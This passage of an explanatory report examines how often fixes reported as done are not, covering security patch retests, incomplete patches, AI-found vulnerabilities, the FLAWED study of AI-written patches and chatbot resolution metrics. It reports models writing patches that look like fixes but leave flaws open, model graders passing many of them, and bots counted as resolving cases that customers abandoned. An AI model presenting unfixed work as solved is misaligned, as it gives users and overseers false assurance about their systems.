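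The 27% applies only to fixes that clients chose to send back for retesting, which were a quarter of all findings. Clients who ask for a retest may be more careful than those who don't, or they may ask mostly about difficult repairs, so the rate for all fixes could be higher or lower. The company confirmed a fix for only 17% of all the findings it reported, and clients didn't request a retest for most of the others.

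AppSec Labs also claims that only 42% of fixes were right the first time, but its own counts cast doubt on this. Confirmed fixes rose by 322, from 524 at the first verdict to 846 at the last, but at most 156 fixes had more than one retest. Many first verdicts must therefore have changed without another test, probably because the label "mitigated but not verified", used in 337 first verdicts, was often provisional.

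Clients took a median of 33 days to submit a fix, and the company took about five hours to report whether it worked. The company believes that clients verify their fixes when the original contract includes a retest, but forget to when they have to arrange one later.

A vulnerability can also return after it has been fixed. Log4Shell, discovered in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, one in ten of the assets it monitored (servers, laptops, web applications and so on) was vulnerable that month. By October 2022, the share had fallen to 2.5%, but 29% of those vulnerable assets had previously been fully fixed.

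The 29% is a share of the assets still vulnerable in October, though people often misread it as the share of repairs that failed. It comes to about 0.7% of all assets. If the same assets had been monitored throughout, roughly 8% of them would have been remediated at some point, and about one in eleven of those would have become vulnerable again. These are rough estimates, because organisations constantly add and retire machines. TechTarget reports that Tenable's chief security officer named newly added vulnerable assets as one cause of recurrence. For instance, restoring a server from an old backup can bring back a flaw removed months earlier.

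### Patches that were incomplete from the start

Sometimes an administrator applies a patch correctly, but the patch itself is faulty. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) examined 8,100 patches for open-source software. They looked for later changes that rewrote the same lines in the same function, then checked the matches by hand. They found that 476 (5.9%) had needed a further patch, and classed 239 of these (3% of the total) as needing it for security reasons. The median wait for the further patch was 64 days.

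In one example, Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, had a flaw that let a malicious link run commands on the user's computer. Its developers blocked links that contained certain terms, but an attacker could get past the block by changing the terms' capitalisation.

The true rate could be higher than these figures because Woo and colleagues left out incomplete patches that were already public knowledge, and only 72% of the 236 such patches they examined showed the pattern their method looks for. It could also be lower, because they counted a later change as security-related if its description contained a word as common as "fix" or "bug". A 2017 study of security fixes estimated that 7% failed to close the hole completely.

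Users usually can't find out that a patch was incomplete. Woo and colleagues found 557 pairs of a first patch and a further one, and public vulnerability databases disclosed only 15% of those pairs. An organisation that installs every patch in the database can therefore still have the flaw, with no sign of it in its records.

Other well-known figures come from tracing newly found flaws back to old patches. The Zero Day Initiative buys details of unpatched flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Its spokesman told Hurley (2022) that 10–20% of the flaws it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. The organisation normally gives vendors 120 days before it publishes a flaw. Gorenc (2022) announced in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that it was cutting this to 30–90 days for flaws left behind by bad patches.

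Google tracks zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that 25% of those detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already made public. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of previously patched vulnerabilities among 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022. For the whole year, *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days. The newest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), covers 90 zero-days from 2025 but doesn't count variants, so it doesn't show whether the problem has improved.

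The 10–40% figures are shares of flaws that researchers sold or attackers used, so they don't measure what share of patches are incomplete. Both groups have good reason to study recent patches, since a patch shows where a weakness was. The figures are better evidence that skilled people look for the gaps in incomplete patches.

Variants also include flaws that developers fixed properly but later reintroduced. Stone (2022) traced one such flaw in the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Developers patched it completely in 2013, a large rewrite of the code reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. A test that repeated the old attack after every code change might have caught it.

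### SharePoint, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Microsoft released a patch for a vulnerability in SharePoint, software that organisations run on their own servers to share documents. Patch Day Alert's *The patch that wasn't* reports that the patch blocked one way of attacking a particular page but left another open. On July 14, researchers at the security company Code White reproduced a bypass against fully patched servers. By July 18, a criminal group was using the remaining flaw to install ransomware.

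Microsoft acknowledged the next day that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update", and then released further patches. Until then, an administrator could truthfully have reported a closed ticket and an installed patch. A scanner that compared version numbers would have found nothing wrong. The attack that the patch was written to stop would probably have failed, so repeating it would not have revealed the problem either.

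The second patch did not fully secure servers that attackers had already entered. Some attackers had copied those servers' machine keys, which are secret values that SharePoint uses to recognise its own data. Anyone with the keys could forge data that the server would trust, even after the update. Microsoft therefore told customers to install the patch, replace the keys and restart the web server.

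### Intruders who outlast the patch

In January 2024, Ivanti disclosed that attackers were exploiting its Connect Secure gateways, which let employees reach a company's network from outside. Customers could check for a break-in with Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which compares a gateway's files with a list of expected files and reports any that are new or altered.

That February, CISA and partner agencies warned that a clean result from the tool could create a false sense of security. In several investigations, CISA had found that the tool failed to detect a compromise. Intruders had overwritten files, changed their timestamps and restored part of the system to its original state, so the comparison found no mismatch. The tool worked as designed, but it compared files at one moment, and customers wanted to know whether anyone had broken in.

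CISA also showed in a laboratory that an attacker could keep full control of a gateway through a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no real intruder who had kept access after the updates and reset it recommended, and that the laboratory method would break the attacker's connection on a customer's live device. The evidence for the missed intrusions is stronger than the evidence for surviving a reset because it comes from real break-ins.

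The firewall maker Fortinet reported a similar problem in April 2025. Attackers had used known vulnerabilities to get into its devices and then created a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, that connected a folder open to outside users with the device's main file system. Updating the firewall closed the original vulnerabilities but left the link in place, so the attackers could still read files, including the device's settings. Fortinet released new versions that remove the link and advised affected customers to treat those settings as compromised.

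A patch does not remove an intruder who has already used the vulnerability to get in. If attackers could have used it before the patch, the security team also needs to search for intruders and replace any passwords and keys they might have copied before closing the ticket. The search should use logs stored off the affected device, because an intruder who controls the device can alter what it reports.

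### What the rules ask for after a fix

Rules and official guidance differ in how much proof they require. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two widely used documents, a guide to patching (SP 800-40) and a catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53). The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, covers organisations that handle card data. CISA issues binding directives to US federal civilian agencies.

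| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-40, revision 4 | Confirm that the patch is installed and has taken effect, then keep monitoring | Action, plus a check that the new code is running |
| NIST SP 800-53, control SI-2 | Test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them | Effect, but before the patch reaches the live system |
| PCI DSS, vulnerability scans | Scan at least every three months and rescan to confirm that the required fixes worked | Effect, as far as a scanner can detect it |
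| PCI DSS, penetration tests | Correct exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to verify the corrections | Effect, through another attack |
| CISA directive 22-01 (2021) | Remediate vulnerabilities in the exploited-vulnerability catalogue by a deadline and report progress | Action |
| CISA emergency directive 25-03 (2025) | Copy the memory of certain Cisco firewalls and send it to CISA | A search for intruders |

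PCI DSS has the clearest requirement for proof that a fix worked. Since March 2025, it has also required scanners to log in for internal scans and organisations to document any systems that can't accept a login. This closes one of the gaps described above. But a retest under PCI DSS covers only what the testers try, and an organisation can pass it while an intruder is already in its systems.

The Cisco directive shows why a regulator might want more than a status report. In November 2025, CISA reviewed agencies' submissions and found that they had marked some devices as patched after updating them to a version that was still vulnerable. Requiring exact version numbers and checking them against the list of safe versions would have caught the error.

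No regulator oversees someone who follows AI advice at home, and most employers won't have a rule for it either. The penetration-test clause is the best one to copy because it requires whoever checks the repair to repeat the original test. After a security repair, searching for intruders is still a separate task.

### AI finds flaws faster than people can check the fixes

AI has put this whole process under strain. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find vulnerabilities in important software. The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for the most serious flaws in those projects, as of May 22, fall steeply from one stage to the next:

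| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
| Assessed candidates confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows are not strict subsets of each other, because the 530 include some flaws that nobody had assessed, which Anthropic passed on at maintainers' request. About 91% of the assessed candidates were real, so false alarms were not the main obstacle. Anthropic attributes the delay to the work people must do to confirm, report and fix flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

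Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because many were still early in the 90-day period. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. Anthropic says serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only flaws that already had a patch, it is too low because it leaves out the slower ones.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it strange that so few flaws had been patched and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic's reason is common and fair: publishing them early would help attackers. But outsiders can't check the totals in the meantime. Anthropic's update also doesn't report how many of the 75 patched flaws anyone tried to exploit again, and high accuracy in finding flaws isn't evidence that the patches work.

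In Patch the Planet, a project by the security company Trail of Bits with OpenAI, engineers write patches alongside software maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, its engineers proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, and maintainers had accepted 37 by publication. Some of the changes added tests or features instead of fixing security flaws, and a maintainer's approval doesn't mean that anyone tried to break the change. Trail of Bits now considers finding bugs easier than the work that follows. That work can still be quick, as when the maintainers of one project, aiohttp, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report.

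Organisations that install the patches face the same increase in volume. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, and Axios reports that defenders may now have hours rather than weeks before attackers exploit a newly published flaw. If a team can verify 20 fixes a week and 200 arrive, it can leave 180 waiting or start closing tickets without verification. Managers would worry about the backlog but would see the closed tickets as a sign of a productive week. In the Horizon3.ai survey, 60% of chief information security officers said that AI was fully integrated into how they manage or fix vulnerabilities, but only 17% independently tested its recommendations with their own tools.

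AI can also help with the checking. Trail of Bits had an AI agent build a system that searches for variants of old, publicly known vulnerabilities, and the system found new flaws with few false alarms. Skilled attackers already search for variants after a patch, and it is now practical for a maintainer to do so first.

### Human fixes and AI fixes

These records can't be compared directly with tests of AI-written patches because they measure different things. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of the AI patches fixed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application. Woo and colleagues found that 5.9% of published patches needed a further patch. These figures don't show that AI patches fail 74% of the time and human ones 6%.

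The figures measure different things. 1Password chose new, complex vulnerabilities, gave the models both correct and incorrect information, and counted unwanted changes as failures. Woo and colleagues studied patches that developers had already reviewed and released, and counted as failures only those that somebody later noticed and changed. A bad patch that nobody revisited would therefore count as a failure in the first study but a success in the second.

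The retests by AppSec Labs are closer to the AI experiments, because both involve attacking the repaired program. But the company's clients chose which fixes to submit, and the company reports only whether each fix closed the hole, not whether it broke something else. The retests also can't serve as a purely human baseline, because the records run to August 2026 and AppSec Labs doesn't report how many of its clients' developers used AI to write the fix.

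## Measuring how often AI advice gives false assurance

The false-assurance rate is the share of cases reported as solved that turn out to be unsolved. Measuring it requires rechecking cases that everyone considers finished, which few people have a reason to do. Published success and failure rates for AI advice usually measure something else, often because they count a different set of cases.

### Which cases to count

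Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a household fault. Of these, 600 follow the advice and 400 then report that the problem is solved. An inspector visits all 400 homes and finds the fault still there in 40.

| The 40 cases as a share of | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 4% | How often does asking lead to false assurance? |
| The 600 people who followed the advice | 6.7% | How risky is it to follow the advice? |
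| The 400 cases reported as solved | 10% | When someone reports a fix, how often are they wrong? |

Someone who signs off on work needs the last figure because they only see cases already marked as solved. If people report every apparent fix, this figure equals *f* / (*r* + *f*) from the first section.

An assistant can lower its false-assurance rate by rarely declaring success. If it reported only its 50 easiest fixes and got one wrong, its rate would be 2%, but it would have solved 49 problems instead of 360. Reports should therefore give the rate alongside the share of all requests that ended in a real fix. In Team Atlanta's rerun of the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, the best combinations of agent and model failed on 29% of the vulnerabilities. Their false-assurance rate was about 20%, if we count every patch that passed the automatic checks as reported solved.

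### Time to discovery and harm

This rate counts a false fix discovered the next morning the same as one that goes undiscovered for five years. The number of undiscovered false fixes at any time does reflect how long they last. It equals the number of new false fixes per month multiplied by the average number of months each one goes undiscovered. If a support team closes 1,000 cases a month and 10% are false fixes that go undiscovered for six months on average, about 600 customers have an undiscovered problem at any time. A reliable recheck one month after closure would reduce that to 100 or fewer, even if the advice didn't improve.

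Researchers can easily underestimate the average time to discovery, because they can only time the false fixes that people have found. If a study ends after six months, those still undiscovered may last much longer. Researchers should record each of these as lasting longer than the time observed and use survival analysis, a set of methods for durations that are only partly known.

The harm from a false fix also varies enormously. In an invented example, 10% of closed dripping-tap cases are false fixes that cost $20 each, an average of $2 per closed case. For gas boilers the rate is only 1%, but each failure costs $50,000, so the average is $500. An average can therefore depend almost entirely on a few terrible cases, and a study of a few hundred repairs may not contain any of them. Reporting the number of false fixes at each level of severity is better than giving only an average.

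### What a sound study would look like

A sound study would use real problems that someone can check without relying on the advice, such as leaks, software faults and billing errors. Researchers would randomly assign people with these problems to get help from an AI assistant or a human adviser.

When a person considers a problem dealt with, the researchers would ask them whether it is solved and how sure they are. Without those answers, the researchers could count how often the advice only appeared to solve the problem, but not how often people were wrongly confident that it had.

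Someone who doesn't know where the advice came from would check every case, or a random sample, after a delay that suits the problem. Hiding the source matters because a checker who expects AI to fail may look harder at the AI cases. The sample must include people who never complained, since those with false assurance don't yet know anything is wrong. If the checker finds a dangerous fault, the researchers have to tell the person immediately, so they would never learn how long the fix would have kept seeming to work.

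The human comparison is necessary because a 10% rate means little alone. Plumbers and colleagues give bad advice too. But random assignment only makes the two groups alike at the start, and the cases that each group closes may differ in difficulty. Suppose each group has 500 people:

| | Human advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as solved | 300 | 450 |
| Really solved | 285 | 414 |
| Reported as solved but unsolved | 15 | 36 |
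| False-assurance rate | 5% | 8% |
| Known to be unsolved | 200 | 50 |

The AI has the higher false-assurance rate, but it also solved 129 more problems, and its extra cases may have been harder. A study that published only the two rates would not show which adviser is better, because that depends on how much harm a false fix does compared with a problem that people know they still have.

Such a study would also need about 630 closed cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 9% and 5%.

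Existing studies cover parts of this measurement, but none gives a false-assurance rate for the problems that ordinary people bring to an assistant. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice randomly assigned people and followed them up, but it measured how they felt rather than whether their problems were solved. AppSec Labs retested real repairs by attacking them, but it tested only those that clients sent back and did not record whether AI had helped. Experiments on AI-written patches give good evidence of whether a patch works, but they usually involve no user whose belief could be recorded.

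### An audit of 200 closed cases

An organisation can estimate its own false-assurance rate without a trial. It can draw 200 cases at random from those it closed last quarter and have someone recheck each one against the original standard for "solved". If 18 turn out to be unsolved, the estimated rate is 18/200, or 9%.

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a range for the true rate:

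(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.09), *n* is the number of cases (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 6% to 14%. If the organisation closed 5,000 cases that quarter, between 290 and 690 of them are probably still unsolved.

| Unsolved cases found | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
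| 18 of 200 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
| 180 of 2,000 | 9% | 8% to 10% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which customers were sampled. If the checker could reach only 160 of the 200 customers and found the 18 unsolved cases among them, the true share in the sample could be anything from 9%, if the other 40 problems were all solved, to 29%, if none were. The checker can also make mistakes. A checker who misses a fifth of unsolved problems, but never marks a solved problem as unsolved, would find 18 when the real number was about 22 or 23.

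The auditor should also look at which cases the failures came from. If 12 of the 18 failures came from the 40 cases about one product, the failure rate is 30% for that product and about 4% for the other cases. The organisation could then recheck all its closed cases about that product first.

### The FLAWED study

A dispute over AI-written security patches shows how much the choice of cases and the definition of success can matter. In August 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password, published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. 1Password revised the study in October.

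The team chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code. Hoodlet said in an interview that the team wanted flaws defenders would rush to fix, because they might turn to an AI for those (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

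ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch every vulnerability 540 times. Each model received nine prompts per vulnerability and worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a test, and exploring freely. Each combination of prompt and way of working ran 20 times. Some prompts included correct information about the cause or the fix, and others included deliberately wrong information.

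This produced 6,480 attempts. The team excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and did nothing else wrong | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, according to 1Password. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let attackers send commands to a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often wrote patches that filtered certain characters out of the user's input, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. The filter may stop the example attack, but an attacker might find another way to write the same command.

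Excluding the 400 attempts makes sense in a test of whether models can work out a fix. Pogorelec describes a similar problem in the study by Le and colleagues, where an agent with web search fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Outside a test, though, looking up a good fix is sensible. The exclusion can't have changed the overall result much. The clean share would have been about 31% if all 400 patches had been clean and about 24% if none had been.

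### Good and bad information

With only correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% with incorrect guidance. 山下 (Yamashita, 2026), in the Japanese article *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, gives a more detailed comparison from the revised paper. With no suggested fix, 24.7% of patches were clean, compared with 7.4% with a plausible but wrong suggestion. In some of these runs, the model's own tools returned information that contradicted the prompt, and the model followed the prompt anyway. A user who passes on a confident but mistaken diagnosis may therefore get worse help than one who only describes the problem.

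The overall 26% is an average over this mixture of prompts, and a different mixture would have changed it. It is also an average over just six vulnerabilities, and the results varied considerably between them. If the 6,080 patches were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But a thousand more patches for one vulnerability would reveal little about the next. If the clean rates for the six had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the margin would be about 21 points either way. Even that margin assumes the team picked the six at random, when in fact it picked them for their difficulty.

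Each attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. One patch in four was clean, so each clean patch cost roughly ten dollars, not counting the work of identifying it. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Wheeler quotes the paper's warning that reviewers could spend most of their time rejecting bad patches. The paper also argues that someone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch often knows enough to write one.

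### Two models as graders

Both models under test graded every patch, and each graded its own patches in a fresh session with a different prompt. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades with equal weight because the models differed in how they graded their own work, and they had people review disagreements between the grades.

Averaging reduces the effect of one model giving its own answers higher grades, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both models make, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, examined the paper for such mistakes. The automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. There were five possible grades, so some of the mismatches may have been between neighbouring ones, such as a clean fix and a fix with a side effect.

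Some errors were more serious. In the Linux kernel, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced an off-by-one error, a bug in which a program miscounts by one. The graders, who had been told to treat the official fix as correct, caught only 24. The official fix contained the same bug, which the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. If all 248 count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from the published 4.5% to about 8%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach only moved the flaw to another part of the program, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

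These errors make the AI patches look better than they were. Ottenheimer's claim that the report is disinformation is hard to reconcile with the direction of these errors or with the researchers' having published them. He has a stronger case against 1Password's own summary, which still leaves out the 65.9% figure after the revision.

The researchers could have corrected the headline figure by having people review a random sample of patches from each grade. If reviewers found that 80% of the patches graded clean and 5% of the others were actually clean, the corrected share of clean patches would be 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.05, or about 24.5%.

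Ottenheimer also objects that the study has no human baseline. He points out that in the two projects where the paper examined a human fix, the first attempt was defective. Two cases are far too few to give a rate, but he is right that without a baseline, the study can't show whether a rushed human developer would have done better than 26% on these six flaws.

### Why one figure is 26% and another is 86%

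In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a review of the study, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". According to the summary in Wheeler's guide, the review found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits also objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available.

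| Figure | Patches counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 6,080, from all prompts | Every known way to exploit the flaw is closed, and the program otherwise works as before |
| 31% | Those with correct guidance | The same |
| 46% | The same 6,080 | The flaw is closed without adding another, even if the program's behaviour changes |
| 86% | A filtered set of 3,067 | The supplied exploit no longer works |

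The 26% and the 86% can both be right, because a patch that blocks the example attack but leaves a second route open counts as a success in the last row and a failure in the first. The two figures come from different sets of patches, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of false fixes. PatchBench applied both kinds of test to the same patches, so its results can be subtracted in this way. As Wheeler notes, Trail of Bits itself acknowledges that 86% is far too generous as a measure of repair.

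News reports added to the confusion. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported that 47% of patches were complete fixes with no new problems. That figure is close to the one in the third row, which includes patches that broke something else. Wheeler adds that news summaries often omitted that all six vulnerabilities were complex.

According to 1Password's figures, misleading prompts explain only a little of the low score, since correct guidance raised the clean rate by just five points. Ottenheimer, writing before the revision, gives a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% figure may use a looser definition of a fix. If it doesn't, misleading prompts explain far more of the failures than 1Password's summary suggests.

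The objection about testing has some independent support. Pogorelec reports that in the study by Le and colleagues, telling the models how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. Forbidding tests could easily lower their success. A study of how models perform under poor conditions is still useful, because many users work that way, but it doesn't measure the best the models can do.

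Newer models don't necessarily score much higher when the standard is strict. *SecProbe* (2026) gave coding agents 353 repair tasks, and the best combination of agent and model, which used GLM-5.3, passed 28% of its runs. The better of two set-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 26%. These percentages are similar to 1Password's, but this is partly a coincidence because the tasks differ. Partial scores give a much more favourable impression. The vulnerable programs averaged 44.5 out of 100 before any repair, and the highest average afterwards was 76.

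Suha Sabi Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the paper claims there is very little earlier work but cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and omits an obvious predecessor from Meta. The paper also contains arithmetic errors and describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review". These faults in its scholarship are a good reason to check its other claims, but they don't show whether its main figure is too high or too low.

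Several parties to this argument had a stake in it. 1Password was launching a research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and the paper criticises two patches from that project. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, notes that all three of the paper's authors did too.

1Password kept the 26.0% figure but narrowed its claim. The revised title refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the company acknowledges that the constraints it set may have limited what the models could produce. It says a developer could plausibly work under those constraints, and that stronger verification should be tested next. It has also released all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, so critics can regrade them.

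Another change, to the team's stated prediction, is less reassuring. In the original paper, the team says it expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, but in the revised summary it says it expected more than 67% of the patches to succeed. The results confirm the first prediction and refute the second, so readers can't tell from these two accounts whether the team was surprised.

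The study did not measure a false-assurance rate, because nobody recorded which patches a model or a developer would have declared finished. The rate would be at least 54% if a developer had accepted every patch, but it could be very low if the developer had tested each one well and rejected most of the bad ones. For now, the OpenSSF guide's advice is reasonable. It says that AI can be especially good at small, local fixes once someone has identified the flaw, but that nobody should presume it has fixed a complex flaw.

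### Customers who don't come back

Companies that sell customer-service bots often charge for each problem solved, so they have to decide millions of times whether a problem was solved. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its bot, Fin. Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks". It charges the same for an "assumed resolution", when the customer leaves without asking for more help.

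Intercom acknowledges on its help page that a conversation still counts as resolved when the customer finds the answer useless and leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't count a conversation that ends with an unanswered question from Fin. But the rules are easy to misunderstand. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread started by bosbeest, Intercom's staff had to correct the company's earlier statement that a reply from a human colleague would cancel the charge.

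Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% for its bot Fin, which more than 7,000 teams use. Since this rate includes assumed resolutions, it measures how often Fin finishes a conversation without a human agent. Some customers in those conversations will have solved their problem, and others will have given up.

A reported resolution rate can rise just because its definition changes. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) divides the cases a bot handles alone into two kinds. In a "verified" resolution, further signals indicate that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. In a "contained" one, no human agent took part and there was no follow-up. Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions until May 18, 2026, when it began to include both. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions, the change raises the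 rate from 40% to 60%, even if the bot's answers stay the same.

Zendesk warned its clients that the rate might rise. It bills only for verified resolutions and shows the two kinds separately, which makes the new report more informative than the old one if managers look at the separate figures as well as the total. Even verification depends on the evidence available in the conversation. Under the rules Zendesk introduced in 2024, a chatbot's resolution counted after 72 hours of inactivity if the conversation met certain conditions and an AI judged the reply relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong.

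Independent follow-up data is scarce. In evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a user of Intercom's forum asked whether anyone had compared Fin's resolutions with later emails and phone calls. The user was considering building a product to do this. None of the replies over the next three months gave a figure for how often customers came back.

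The closest thing to a measurement came from a participant who had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month. Typically, only a handful were counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. That is encouraging, but it is one person's informal account, and the participant didn't describe how they chose or checked the cases. They also blamed most of these failures on customers who hadn't followed the instructions or didn't like the correct answer, but a customer who still can't log in has an unsolved problem, whoever is to blame.

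In such a case, the customer knows that the problem remains, and the false assurance belongs to the manager who reads the dashboard. Another participant in the thread suggested a way to find these cases:

1. Export the resolved conversations with each customer's email address or account number.
2. Match them with the same customer's later contacts by email, phone or a new chat.
3. Flag any contact within 72 hours, then repeat with seven days.
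4. Read a sample to see which contacts are about the same problem.

The result is still a minimum, because many people with an unsolved problem never write again. If 4% of customers whose cases were marked "resolved" write again about the same problem, and only one in four customers with an unsolved problem does so, the true share of unsolved cases is 16%. To estimate how many customers with unsolved problems don't write again, the company would have to contact a random sample of those who didn't.

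Customers who believe the bot are the hardest to find this way. Fin can also carry out tasks such as issuing refunds, and a customer who reads that a refund is on its way will probably thank it and leave. That counts as a confirmed resolution even if the refund never went through. Participants in evidueMaker's thread recommended comparing such conversations with the company's payment records, which would reveal the missing refund before the customer notices.
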